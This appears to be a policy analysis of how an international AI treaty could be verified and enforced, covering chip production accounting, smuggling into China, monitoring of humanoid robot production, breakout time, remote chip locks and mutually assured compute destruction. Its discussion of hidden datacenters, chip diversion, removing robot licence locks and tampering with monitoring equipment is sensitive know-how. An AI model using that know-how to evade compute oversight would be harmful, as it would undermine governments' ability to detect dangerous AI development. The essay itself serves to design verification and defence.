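How accurate the accounts need to be depends on the treaty's purpose. Under a cap that lets the stock double each year, a 1.7% error equals about nine days of growth, which hardly matters. But the MIRI drafts require monitoring for any cluster above 16 H100s. In 2025 the industry made enough chips for more than 900,000 clusters of that size, whereas the plutonium plant makes enough plutonium for about 1,000 bombs a year (own calculations). Material accounting is therefore accurate enough to enforce a production cap, but only a record of every chip could show that nobody has assembled a small unmonitored cluster.

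### Article VI

Article VI of the proposed treaty on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website suggests monitoring HBM production, the manufacture of logic dies and all later steps, including packaging, testing and server assembly, as well as key inputs such as EUV machines. According to the proposal, this would have little effect on other industries. Phone chips come from some of the same production lines, but inspectors can recognise current AI chips by their large memory and by circuits specialised for matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI.

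The treaty presumes approval for sales of AI chips between members, but not for sales of the equipment to make them. The drafters treat the two differently because AI chips last only a few years, while a factory can supply new ones for much longer. They worry most about a country that joins, builds up a supply chain with other members' help and then withdraws.

A country that imported 162,000 B200s, the number that 10,000 wafers yield, would have that many chips until they wore out. A country that imported the equipment to process 10,000 wafers a month could make 1.9 million of them every year (own calculation), assuming it also had memory, packaging and trained engineers. It would be hard to get all of these without foreign help, so equipment controls would be most useful if they covered packaging and memory tools as well as lithography.

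Countries outside the treaty could not buy chips, but they could rent chips located in member countries over the internet, because the new international agency would already be monitoring them. The drafters would consider cutting off remote access too, if necessary. They see the right to make and own chips without interference as an incentive to join. This incentive depends on members controlling the supply chain's chokepoints, so any new supplier outside the treaty would weaken both the incentive and the monitoring.

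### Chip tracking, transfer controls and fab controls

In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory ask which of these measures would keep working if a dangerous AI system needed fewer and fewer chips. They compare eight proposals for AI agreements or ways of verifying them. Six include some tracking of chip production, but only three include inspections of chip plants, or fabs, and only two include production caps.

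One proposed scheme for new chips has three elements. Under chip tracking, inspectors follow each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging until it is installed in a monitored datacenter. Under transfer controls, requests to send chips outside the monitored system are refused by default. Fab controls halt production at any plant that inspectors can't track, and requests to transfer manufacturing equipment are also refused by default.

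Chip tracking and transfer controls don't depend directly on cluster size, since inspectors follow every chip whether the limit is 100,000 or 16. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that with a lower limit, a thief would need to steal fewer chips to exceed it. With eight chips per server, an illegal cluster of 10,000 H100s would take 1,250 stolen servers, while a cluster just above MIRI's limit would take three (own calculation). Two or three servers might go missing in an ordinary warehouse error, so the scheme would still work in principle at MIRI's limit but would need almost perfect records.

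At present nobody could build a plant for leading AI chips in secret, because it would be too large and complex, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to hold for some years. Controls on chip plants would weaken if older or fewer chips became enough for a dangerous system, because a smaller plant could then make them. Even that plant would be easier to find than the datacenter that used its chips, so they think the search for hidden datacenters would fail before the search for hidden plants.

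The table shows why, using their estimates.

| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | Continuous power | What is visible outside | Known datacenters at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large water-cooling plant, unusual for the building's size | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive; fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

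The estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents is the smallest datacenter satellites can reliably find comes from a single project. Its program for searching satellite images recognised every datacenter above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that. Koopmanschap and Barten say that intelligence agencies may do better, but that even a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape notice if a government actively hid it.

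This makes control of new production more important. If some chips were secretly diverted each year, the search for hidden datacenters would never end and would become harder as the limit fell.

### Cost, intrusion and readiness

Inspectors would probably have to start with simple, intrusive methods. Scher and colleagues, like Koopmanschap and Barten, would first give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, then move to tamper-resistant monitoring inside or beside the chips as the technology matured. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander estimates that the monitoring equipment for datacenters would take one or two years to prepare. Counting stacks and reading serial numbers requires no new technology, so governments could begin to monitor production before they could monitor use.

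According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) is one of the few papers to combine inspections of chip plants with production tracking and a register of chip locations. It adds cameras, surprise inspections, interviews and protection for whistleblowers. Combining methods is expensive, but a government that defeated one would still have to defeat the rest. The cost rises as the maximum permitted cluster size falls, because more owners could break the rules and more sites would need monitoring.

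One of the most common objections to Plan A, according to Astral Codex Ten, is that its chip rules amount to a "global panopticon". The objection is weak at the production stage, because nearly all the inspections would fall on a few large companies. It is stronger for datacenters, where inspectors might see customers' work, and would be stronger still if the limit were lowered to cover facilities as small as a university's computer room.

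Yield may be the most sensitive number for chip companies. A rival that knew TSMC's yield could work out its costs, and material accounting requires this figure at every step. To protect it, inspectors could check the totals on site and report only whether the accounts balance. China and the United States would both have to trust those inspectors.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not address such legal and commercial obstacles, or how Washington and Beijing would check each other's enforcement. Taiwan is the obvious case, since any monitoring scheme would have to cover its plants, but China claims the island and few states recognise its government. IAEA inspections of Taiwan's nuclear sites offer a precedent. They take place under a 1971 agreement to which the United States is also a party.

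### How many chips have already escaped

AI chips may come from only a few factories, but many more parties handle them soon after they leave. Despite American export controls in force since 2022, smugglers have moved a great many chips to China.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most thorough estimate of how much AI computing power has been smuggled into China. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's.

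Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. The first starts with indictments and news reports, which cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents allegedly diverted from legitimate channels. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases gives a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese black market by the amount each seems to handle, which gives about 700,000. The two estimates overlap a good deal, but both depend on guesses about undetected activity. Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect between 10% and 80% of diverted chips, and bases its central guess of 25% partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

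The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) similarly estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of around 140,000. This estimate and Epoch AI's are not fully independent, because Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

Two large cases make up most of the public allegations. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company, although the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's own count at the company's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. Material accounting is meant to reveal gaps like this one of about 50,000. The gap doesn't prove that any of the missing processors went to China,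 and no court has ruled on it.

C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) describes purchases too small to show up in almost any total. C4ADS reviewed Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million. Many of the chips were part of large orders for a wide range of products. That number would matter little in a race between countries, but if all the chips were as powerful as an H100, they would be more than three times MIRI's limit for an unmonitored cluster.

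American officials have hidden location trackers in the packaging of some Dell and Super Micro servers, but only in shipments already under investigation, according to Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025). CNAS (2026) recommends chips that can verify their own location and stricter controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

There might be much less smuggling than this under a treaty. Today only one of the two governments forbids the trade, since reselling the chips is legal in China. If both enforced the same rules, private smugglers would have no safe market. But a government that wanted a secret stock of chips could use the same brokers and protect them, and the record since 2022 suggests that paperwork and occasional visits would not stop it.

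### New plants and older processes

Advanced chip production is also spreading to more sites. The Atlantic Council notes that successive American governments have encouraged new advanced plants at home because they consider reliance on Taiwan a strategic weakness. The new plants would be in countries likely to join an agreement, so they would require more inspectors but would not create a serious gap in monitoring.

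Packaging may spread faster. Intel has a rival method, EMIB, that doesn't depend on TSMC. According to a May 2026 report by the market researcher TrendForce, cited by the technology blog Live in the Future, SK Hynix was testing EMIB with HBM, and Google and Amazon were evaluating it for their next chips. If they adopt it, inspectors will need access to more packaging plants. But the companies involved are all large and well known, so the number of sites would probably remain manageable.

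Older processes are a greater concern because they don't need EUV machines, the narrowest chokepoint in the supply chain. Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of 2020, was made with a seven-nanometre process that uses DUV machines instead. By Epoch AI's conversion, about 3.2 A100s equal one H100, so a hidden plant of that generation would need to make roughly three times as many chips, with the wafers, memory and electricity to match (own calculation). That would hinder a state but not stop it, and DUV machines are far more common than EUV machines. A register of lithography equipment should therefore include DUV machines.

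China already owns DUV machines and has used them to make AI chips. If it joined an agreement as a full member, the agreement would put inspectors in SMIC's plants. If it stayed out, the other parties would have to rely on its need for foreign machines and memory, which will shrink as Chinese suppliers improve.

### Plan A's figure of 98.5%

In Plan A's supplement on covert projects, the AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips under an agreement. *Introducing Plan A* briefly explains that most AI chips are in datacenters too large to hide, and that inspectors could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The estimate is for around 2029, and nobody has yet tried to locate chips on that scale.

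The 98.5% figure also seems to apply to each country separately. Alexander writes that the US could be confident of knowing where at least 98.5% of China's chips are, and that China could be equally confident about US chips. This reading fits the scenario's other numbers. A covert project in Plan A has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, and the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. If 500,000 is 1.5% of one country's chips, that country has about 33 million, or a sixth of the world total (own calculation).

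Public records account for far less than 98.5% of chips today. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million (78%) of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It has found the buildings that house only 15%, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder and leave about a million chips (5%) unaccounted for. Governments could trace more chips with customs files, electricity records and spies.

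Customer records are least helpful for tracing smuggled chips, which may account for a third of China's computing power. Nvidia's records of those chips end at a front company in another country. Smuggled chips would be a smaller share of the total as it grew, but even 660,000 of them would be 2% of a Chinese stock of 33 million (own calculation), more than the 1.5% that Plan A allows for everything hidden.

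The estimate becomes much more believable if governments start registering new chips well before they sign an agreement. If they registered every new chip for two years while the stock grew 3.3x a year, chips made before registration began would make up about 9% of the total. If inspectors could trace 78% of those older chips, as Epoch AI can today, 2% of all chips would still be missing. Tracing about five in six of the older chips would bring the share of all chips accounted for to 98.5% (own calculations).

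## Monitoring robot production

Inspectors can track AI chips because only a few plants make them and because some inputs, such as high-bandwidth memory, go almost entirely into AI chips. Neither is true of robots. CSET cites a count of at least 38 companies developing humanoids. Each robot maker uses its own mix of parts, and the suppliers sell mostly to other industries.

### The parts of a humanoid

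Epoch AI compared the world's yearly output of the main parts of a humanoid robot with the number of each in a typical humanoid. The last column of the table shows how many humanoids a year each part's output would be enough for if robot makers bought all of it.

| Part | Main suppliers | Other users | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | Japanese, German and Chinese firms | Factory machinery, vehicles | 500,000 |
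| Cycloidal reducers | Nabtesco and Sumitomo (Japan), Chinese rivals | Industrial arms | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | Harmonic Drive Systems (Japan), about 80% | Industrial arms, aerospace | 1 million |
| Torque sensors, precise encoders | Many specialist firms | Machine tools, cars | 1.25 million |
| Servo motors | Many firms | Machine tools, packaging lines | 4.5 million |
| Rare-earth magnets | China, about 90% | Electric cars, wind turbines | No estimate |
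| Batteries | CATL (China) and other large makers | Electric cars, power storage | At least 500 million (own calculation) |
| Cameras | Sony (Japan) and others | Phones, cars | More than 1 billion |
| Onboard processors | Nvidia for the most powerful | Cars, other machines | Tens of millions |

Reducers are the main limit on humanoid production. A reducer is a compact gearbox between a motor and a joint that trades speed for torque, so that a small, fast motor can lift a heavy limb. Epoch AI's typical humanoid has six planetary reducers, mostly in joints that carry weight, and four cycloidal ones in joints such as the elbows. Factories make about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough of each for about 500,000 humanoids, or roughly 30 times the output of 2025. More dexterous hands would lower that number. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each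 hand, and if most manufacturers copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple.

Epoch AI expects reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. A surge in demand might raise output 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million. Reducers must be accurate to a few micrometres, whereas advanced chips require nanometre accuracy, and reducer plants don't need clean rooms. Chinese firms already undercut Japanese ones and work close to the companies that assemble the robots.

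Rare-earth magnets, which make small motors strong, are a narrower chokepoint because fewer countries produce them. China began to require export licences for some of them in April 2025. Elon Musk said that the requirement was affecting Tesla's Optimus robot and that China wanted assurances that the magnets would have no military use. Officials who issue such licences learn what foreign buyers plan to build. But other governments could not rely on Chinese licences to check Chinese factories. Cars and wind turbines also use far more of these magnets than robots do.

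### Counting reducers

Monitoring a scarce component is useful only while its substitutes are poor, and robot designers have better substitutes for reducers than chip designers have for high-bandwidth memory. CSET lists direct-drive joints, which need no reducer, among the mechanisms in today's humanoids. Wheels can replace legs and the reducers in them. Epoch AI notes that the software company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers, so better software can sometimes make up for a simpler hand. If inspectors counted reducers, a manufacturer trying to exceed a cap would have a strong reason to try all of these substitutes.

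The bigger problem today is that robots account for so little of the market. Humanoids took only about 3% of the planetary and cycloidal reducers made in 2025. If 1% of the world's supply went missing, those reducers would be enough for 5,000 humanoids, almost a third of that year's output (own calculations). Inspectors would also struggle to tell what kind of robot the missing parts had been used in. A humanoid contains 20 to 40 reducers and an industrial arm usually six or seven, so a million missing reducers could mean 25,000 humanoids or about 150,000 arms (own calculation).

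Counting parts would also burden many firms that have nothing to do with robots. If humanoids came to use most of the world's reducers, this would be less of a problem and material accounting would work better. But robots would still lack the fixed number of parts per unit that makes the method effective for chips.

### Inspecting assembly plants

Inspectors at an assembly plant could count finished robots and test what they can do. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 offers a precedent. For 13 years, the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants to check outgoing vehicles big enough to hold a banned missile.

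A humanoid fits in a small van and can be made without a large building. By Epoch AI's figures, a factory needs about 11 square feet of floor space for each humanoid it makes in a year. A plant that made 10,000 a year would cover about one and a half football pitches (own calculation) and look like any other warehouse from above, so it would be much harder to find than a chip plant.

Large plants would be visible, but firms could convert existing car plants within months. At the same output per square foot, Ford's 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville could make about 270,000 humanoids a year, or 17 times the world's output in 2025 (own calculations). Inspectors would therefore need to visit car plants occasionally to check for conversions. Inspections would be quite intrusive for robot makers, whose rivals would like to see their production lines, but would barely affect other manufacturers.

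Inspections would miss undeclared workshops and robots shipped as kits for assembly elsewhere. Company statements are a poor substitute for inspections. According to CSET, the electronics manufacturer Foxconn announced in 2011 that it would have a million robots in its factories by 2014, but it had installed 40,000 by 2016.

### A licence for every robot

Governments could also count robots in use, as they count cars. Each robot would have a serial number in a register and a digital licence that expired after, say, a month. Its processor would not start the motors without a current licence. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds et al., 2025), a RAND paper about preventing the mass hijacking of robots, suggests that robots could broadcast their location and status, and could accept software updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station. Both measures would support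 a licensing scheme, and the same station could renew the licence.

A register would reveal imports, robots that had moved and robots that had stopped reporting. The authority could also use it to change a robot's weight in the count when new software made the robot more capable. The register would miss any robot whose maker had left out the lock or whose owner had removed it. Private owners might rarely manage to remove the lock, but a government could order this for thousands of robots at once.

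Inspectors would have to check robots in use to find unregistered ones. Vermeer and colleagues doubt that audits and inspections could keep up with the number of robots likely to be deployed. If an inspector checked 20 robots a day on 220 days a year, checking each of the 80 million robots in Plan A's American cap once a year would take about 18,000 inspectors (own calculation), while the IAEA has a few hundred. Random sampling would require far fewer, but they would need access to homes, private factories and military bases. This makes licensing the most intrusive of these methods for ordinary owners, particularly if a household robot has to broadcast its location.

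It would also create a new weakness, because whoever controlled the licence server could switch off a country's robot workforce. No major power would give a rival or an international agency that control, so each country would probably run its own server and give inspectors the totals and access to a sample. The register would then be only as reliable as the inspectors' checks.

### Special economic zones

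Plan A describes a scenario in which governments confine AI-run industry to special economic zones and monitor them much as they monitor datacenters. Inspectors would watch the roads, railways and power lines that cross a zone's boundary. They could count the robots leaving, and compare the robots inside with the materials and electricity that went in. They would not need to know which type of gearbox a robot contained. A large automated plant outside a zone would be evidence of a violation whatever it made, and it would be easier to detect such a plant by satellite than to tell a robot factory from a furniture warehouse.

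Zones leave most existing industry unaffected only if negotiators can distinguish AI-run plants from ordinary factory automation. The difference is largely in the software, which inspectors can't see from outside. Small automated workshops would be easy to miss for the same reason.

Robots are also most useful where people live, and in the scenario machines do most of the work by the mid-2030s. Either the zones would then contain most of the economy, or many robots would work outside them and need another form of monitoring. It seems more practical to keep the factories that make robots inside zones and to register the robots that leave.

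### Control through computing

A treaty that already tracked AI chips might control robots through the chips they depend on. How well this would work depends on where a robot's AI model runs. *Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026) reports that the industry hasn't settled on an approach. The American company Figure runs its whole model on board its humanoids. Physical Intelligence runs its π0.7 model on an H100 chip away from the robot. Nvidia's DreamZero needs two datacenter processors to update a robot's actions about seven times a second.

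Many of these models have two layers. A planning layer processes the scene and selects an action a few times a second, and it can work with a short delay. An action layer turns the plan into motor commands hundreds of times a second, so it must run on the robot. General-purpose robots need a large planning layer, which is the part worth moving to a datacenter. A datacenter chip draws 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts, more than a humanoid robot's whole body uses in normal motion. Robots that do one fixed job need little planning and can do all their computing on board, as most factory arms do.

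In a test by Chiam and colleagues, one Nvidia B300 could serve seven robots, although they did not check how well robots would perform their tasks at the faster settings used. At that rate, a server with eight B300s would serve 56 robots. Such a server exceeds the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100s, so under that agreement even a modest robot factory might need a monitored server room (own calculation). Inspectors there could refuse service to robots without a licence.

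A cap on chips would do little to limit the number of robots, though. At seven robots per chip, 80 million of them would need about 11 million B300s, less than 1% of the 5 billion H100-equivalents that the scenario allows the United States in 2032 (own calculation).

Production is harder to control for robots that run their AI on onboard chips. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, the best processor of this kind, has about a tenth of the computing power of a B200, or roughly a quarter of an H100's. About 65 robots with Thors in one warehouse would exceed the MIRI threshold (own calculations), even though the threshold is meant for AI training. The chips would also be hard to find in factory records. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a million of them would take about 10,000 wafers, or 0.3% of the advanced wafers produced worldwide in 2025 (own calculation).

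The chance to control robots through datacenters may not last either. If a B300 has 14 times the computing power of a Thor and serves seven robots, each robot uses the computing power of about two Thors. If algorithms became three times as efficient in a year, one Thor could do the same work (own calculation). But developers might use that gain to run bigger planning models instead, and the robots would then still need datacenters.

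### China's share and the American restrictions

Any monitoring scheme would depend heavily on access to China, which installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to Semafor, compared with 9,100 in India. Kabir (2026), in *The FCC was right to ban Chinese robots*, says Chinese factories have about five times as many robots at work as American factories, though he runs an American robotics company and is arguing for government support.

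China's share of production is less certain. The International Federation of Robotics reports that Chinese firms supplied 57% of the industrial robots installed in China in 2024. Those robots made up about 31% of the world's new industrial robots (own calculation), not counting exports or the robots that Japanese and European companies build in China. The Chinese company Unitree has about 40% of the market for four-legged robots, and Chinese firms made most of the humanoids sold in 2025.

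The United States has responded by restricting imports. On 28 July, its communications regulator, the FCC, added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List (FCC, 2026). Equipment on this list can't get the authorisation that most electronic devices need for import or sale in the United States. The notice's two stated reasons are dependence on foreign suppliers and the danger that someone could take control of the robots remotely or use them to spy on Americans.

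The rule covers only new models and applies to every foreign country, although press reports often call it a ban on Chinese robots. According to an FCC (2026) fact sheet issued the same day, shops may keep importing and selling models that are already authorised, and the rule doesn't affect purchases by the federal government. The House of Representatives passed a separate bill on 22 July that would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb.

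The definition covers more than humanoids. According to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, it includes ground robots weighing more than 4.4 pounds that can move around, work at a distance from an operator, sense their surroundings and connect to a network. It excludes fixed industrial arms, and separate rules cover drones and connected cars. A robot is generally exempt from the restriction if it is made in the United States and American parts account for more than 65% of the cost of its components, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029.

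Manufacturers can also ask for an exemption. They have to disclose their owners, list every component and commit to a plan for moving production to the United States. The first two exemptions went to the Swedish lawnmower maker Husqvarna and to ANSCER Robotics of India in September and have no expiry date, according to Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers*. By late October, five more companies had exemptions, one for its entire class of automated guided vehicles (Steptoe, *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals*, 2026).

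None of this limits production. The FCC authorises models, so a company with an approved model may sell any number of them. A Chinese manufacturer that loses American customers can sell at home or in other countries, and the exemptions encourage firms to build more factories in the United States, so total output could rise.

The rules produce lists of components that would help treaty inspectors work out how many robots a given number of parts could make. The rules also show how laborious it is to check components. Since 13 October the FCC has refused authorisation to many products that contain processors or similar components from certain listed companies, and it soon took action against two products with chips from a Huawei subsidiary. Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) points out that manufacturers have no central list of the companies whose components they must avoid.

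### Military robots

Harack and colleagues conclude that states can't yet verify rules on datacenter computation but probably could after five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about mobile devices. For AI-enabled weapons, they rate verification as "very limited" today and only "limited" after the same effort. Armed forces would have to show a rival how their weapons work, which could reveal weaknesses. Mobile devices also pose their own technical problems.

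Counting devices is easier than checking that they follow detailed rules about how they behave. Under the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, inspectors counted tanks and artillery without needing to know how an army planned to use them. But tanks are easy to recognise as military equipment, whereas the same robot might load trucks for a supermarket or an army.

Exempting military robots would be simplest, but governments would then have a reason to call more of their robots military. The Soviet Union tried something similar with the 1990 treaty when it transferred three army divisions to the navy and claimed that the limits no longer applied to their equipment. Counting military robots under the same cap would remove that incentive, but inspectors would need at least occasional access to bases and arms factories.

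### Factories that make their own parts

The hardest case for all these methods is a group of automated factories that makes its own components. Once robots can make reducers, motors and sensors on site, suppliers' sales records no longer show how many robots the factories can build. Such factories could also use designs that no commercial firm would choose, with heavier gears or weaker motors, because cheap robot labour would make up for some of the inefficiency.

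Processors would probably be the last parts that robot makers had to buy. But a state could stockpile them, since a million would fit in a small warehouse. It could also use older ones. Samsung made Nvidia's previous robot processor, the Jetson Orin, with a less advanced process.

Inspectors would then have to look for the factories. At an average of 400 watts each, 25,000 robots would use 10 megawatts, about as much as the smallest datacenter that satellites can reliably find. A million would use 400 megawatts (own calculations), and the factories' machinery would use additional power. But an aluminium smelter can use that much, so high power consumption alone would be weak evidence of a robot factory. Metal deliveries and the number of human workers would be better clues, because it would be hard to explain why a plant with almost nobody on site took in thousands of tonnes of steel a month.

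Zones would be most valuable here, because inspectors at a boundary can measure what goes in and out even if they know nothing about the supply chain inside. They would still have to search for hidden factories outside the zones. A secret complex that started with 10,000 robots and doubled that number every year would take about six and a half years to reach a million, and one that quadrupled it every year would take about three (own calculations).

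## Cheating, withdrawal and whether the permitted stock should grow

Detecting a violation helps only if other governments can respond before the violator gains an advantage they can't reverse. How long they have depends on how much hardware the violator already owns, so the size of the permitted stock affects how well they can enforce the agreement. Plan A lets the stock grow and relies on a drastic response to a breach. Several critics would keep it smaller instead.

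### Breakout time

Breakout time is the time a party needs, once it stops complying, to gain a decisive advantage. In nuclear diplomacy, where the term is common, it usually means the time a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran wanted to lengthen that from two or three months to at least a year. Under a chip agreement, the most feared breakout would be a government or company using its lawful chips to start an intelligence explosion. Other governments can stop it if

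detection time + decision time + response time < breakout time

A larger stock of chips shortens the breakout time. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a country one year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033, because it would have so many more chips. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the note on the industrial explosion, cites a more general estimate by the AI Futures Project in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Ten times as much computing power would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If breakout takes a year when the agreement begins, then once the stock has grown by a factor of C it takes

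365 ÷ C^0.7 days

because 10^0.7 is about 5. The table applies this formula to three of the rules described earlier. It assumes that the stock grows as fast as each rule allows and ignores better algorithms (own calculations).

| Rule | At the start | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed stock cap | 365 days | 365 days | 365 days | 365 days |
| Growth-rate cap, 2x a year | 365 days | 138 days | 52 days | 20 days |
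| Growth-rate cap, 4x a year | 365 days | 52 days | 8 days | 1 day |

The shortest breakout times are doubtful. A commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* pointed out that some research steps take a fixed amount of time. If an experiment has to run for a week, extra chips don't shorten it. If 5% of the year's work can't go any faster, breakout would take at least 18 days, however many chips the violator had (own calculation). Two governments would still have little time to establish what had happened and decide what to do.

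Under a 4x cap, monthly inspections would be too slow within about three years, since a violator could start the day after a visit (own calculation). Kokotajlo proposes that developers instead publish their research datacenters' logs in real time, so that rival companies and foreign governments could spot a dangerous project at once. Davidson doubts this would work reliably against a determined government, which might tamper with the monitoring equipment or use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in it. He proposes training AIs everywhere to refuse such work, but admits that the people who strengthen the monitoring also have to study its weaknesses.

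A party might also leave openly. Arms treaties usually allow this after a period of notice, which is three months under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and was six months under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. A party that needed only a few weeks to reach superintelligence could do so before the notice period ended. To guard against this, a chip treaty could require a departing party, before inspectors leave, to shut down the chips it gained under the agreement.

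### Withheld equipment and sanctions

The mildest response is for members to stop selling the violator chips, memory, lithography machines and spare parts. This works only if the countries that control these supplies act together and the violator depends on them. Even then, it affects only future production, and most of the violator's existing chips would keep running for years. Withholding supplies is therefore a good response to a party that builds too many chips or hides a new plant, but it would do almost nothing to stop one that uses its existing datacenters for forbidden research.

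Economic sanctions affect more of the violator's economy but also take time. The 2015 deal with Iran had an unusually strong mechanism, known as snapback, that could restore United Nations sanctions in 30 days without any permanent member of the Security Council being able to veto it. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, after the United States had left. By early 2023, an American official estimated that Iran could produce enough fissile material for one bomb in about 12 days, but Britain, France and Germany did not start the snapback process until August 2025. Governments thus hesitated for years over a decision much less drastic than bombing. Even the 30 days alone would be too long in the later years of an agreement that let the chip stock grow.

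Plan A proposes tariffs and trade restrictions for smaller disputes. Kokotajlo gives the example of a company that develops a way for AI systems to keep learning on the job, which might make existing alignment methods fail. If the company's own regulator allowed the work, other governments could threaten tariffs, export controls or even exclusion from the next Olympics. He expects that the more a project frightened the major powers, the less likely it would be to go ahead.

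*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A describes in detail how each side could destroy the other's computing power but contains no procedures for making decisions. This gap matters because, without an agreed way to settle whether a new training method is too dangerous, a government that loses the argument has to choose between giving in and making threats.

### Disabling chips

Switching off the chips would be a much faster response. Under Plan A, new American chips would work only while they kept receiving coded messages from China, and new Chinese chips would need them from the United States. Manufacturers would have to build this lock into every new chip, but older chips would not have it. Each government would also have to be sure that the other had no secret way around the lock.

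The messages would also have to expire quickly. If each lasted 30 days, a violator's chips could run for up to 30 days after its rival stopped sending messages. Under a 4x cap, the breakout time would fall below 30 days within three years (own calculation). Daily messages would solve this problem, but then a cut cable or a software fault could shut down much of a country's economy.

A large advantage of locks over the other fast responses is that a government can undo its decision. If it cuts off the messages because of a false alarm, it can resume them. It could also disable a small share of the chips as a warning, which would be far easier to order than an attack.

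### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A adds a cruder method in case a government bypasses the locks. The United States would build its new datacenters in a country such as Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could seize or destroy the other's datacenters. Kokotajlo expects that staff would destroy the chips if their datacenter were about to be seized. The AI Futures Project calls this arrangement mutually assured compute destruction.

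Building abroad is meant to avoid a war. An attack on datacenters in northern Virginia, close to Washington, could easily start one, whereas losing a site in Mongolia would mainly do economic damage. Kokotajlo thinks many countries would volunteer as hosts in return for money, a share in the datacenters or influence over AI. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient pieces of land rather than sovereign states with their own interests.

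Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already proposed a looser kind of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which needs no treaty. They argue that a state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that sabotage would be relatively easy. Plan A would instead have both sides make their own datacenters easy to destroy, so that neither had to rely on its skill at sabotage.

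Only datacenters built after the deal would be at risk, since the aim is to return both countries to roughly where they started. According to Davidson, countries would keep computing power in storage in proportion to their shares before the deal, about 80% for the United States and 8% for China. By 2040 the United States would have 35% of the lawful chips in use and China 20%. If China carried out its threat and the United States responded in kind, the American advantage would rise from less than 2:1 to 10:1. China would have to accept that loss to punish an American violation.

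Destruction might also come too late. Davidson describes a violator that copies its new models and research out of the datacenters as it goes, so that it still has a head start after the chips are gone. The violator might also fly in troops to defend the sites, so Davidson suggests banning each country's armed forces from the area around its own datacenters. If a third major power such as Europe caught up, some of its datacenters would have to be within reach of the United States and some within reach of China. The United States would then depend on China to destroy part of Europe's computing power, and China and Europe together could start an intelligence explosion that the United States could not stop.

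Davidson worries most that a government able to destroy its rival's datacenters would choose not to. Under nuclear deterrence, the United States doesn't attack Russia because Russia would strike back. The same reasoning would discourage China from destroying American datacenters, even if the United States were violating the limits, because China would lose its own in return.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let p be the chance that the violation ends in disaster for the other country, L the loss in that case, and C the cost of losing its own datacenters. The threatened government should act if

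p · L > C

If it considers disaster ten times as bad as losing its datacenters, it should act once it thinks the chance of disaster is above 10%. But the harm from losing the datacenters (C) rises as more of the economy comes to depend on AI. If C triples while the harm from disaster (L) stays the same, the threshold rises to 30% (own calculation). The threat therefore becomes less credible as the stock grows, and the breakout time also gets shorter.

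Kokotajlo accepts that the cost would be enormous and considers this necessary, since governments might otherwise destroy datacenters over a trade dispute. He also accepts that a future American president might announce a supposedly safe path to superintelligence and correctly guess that nobody would stop it. He would still prefer this to the present situation, because the other governments would have had years to examine the safety case and would have held back only if they found the risk fairly low. This is a reasonable defence if they hold back because the safety case convinces them, but not if they do so because the cost of acting is too high.

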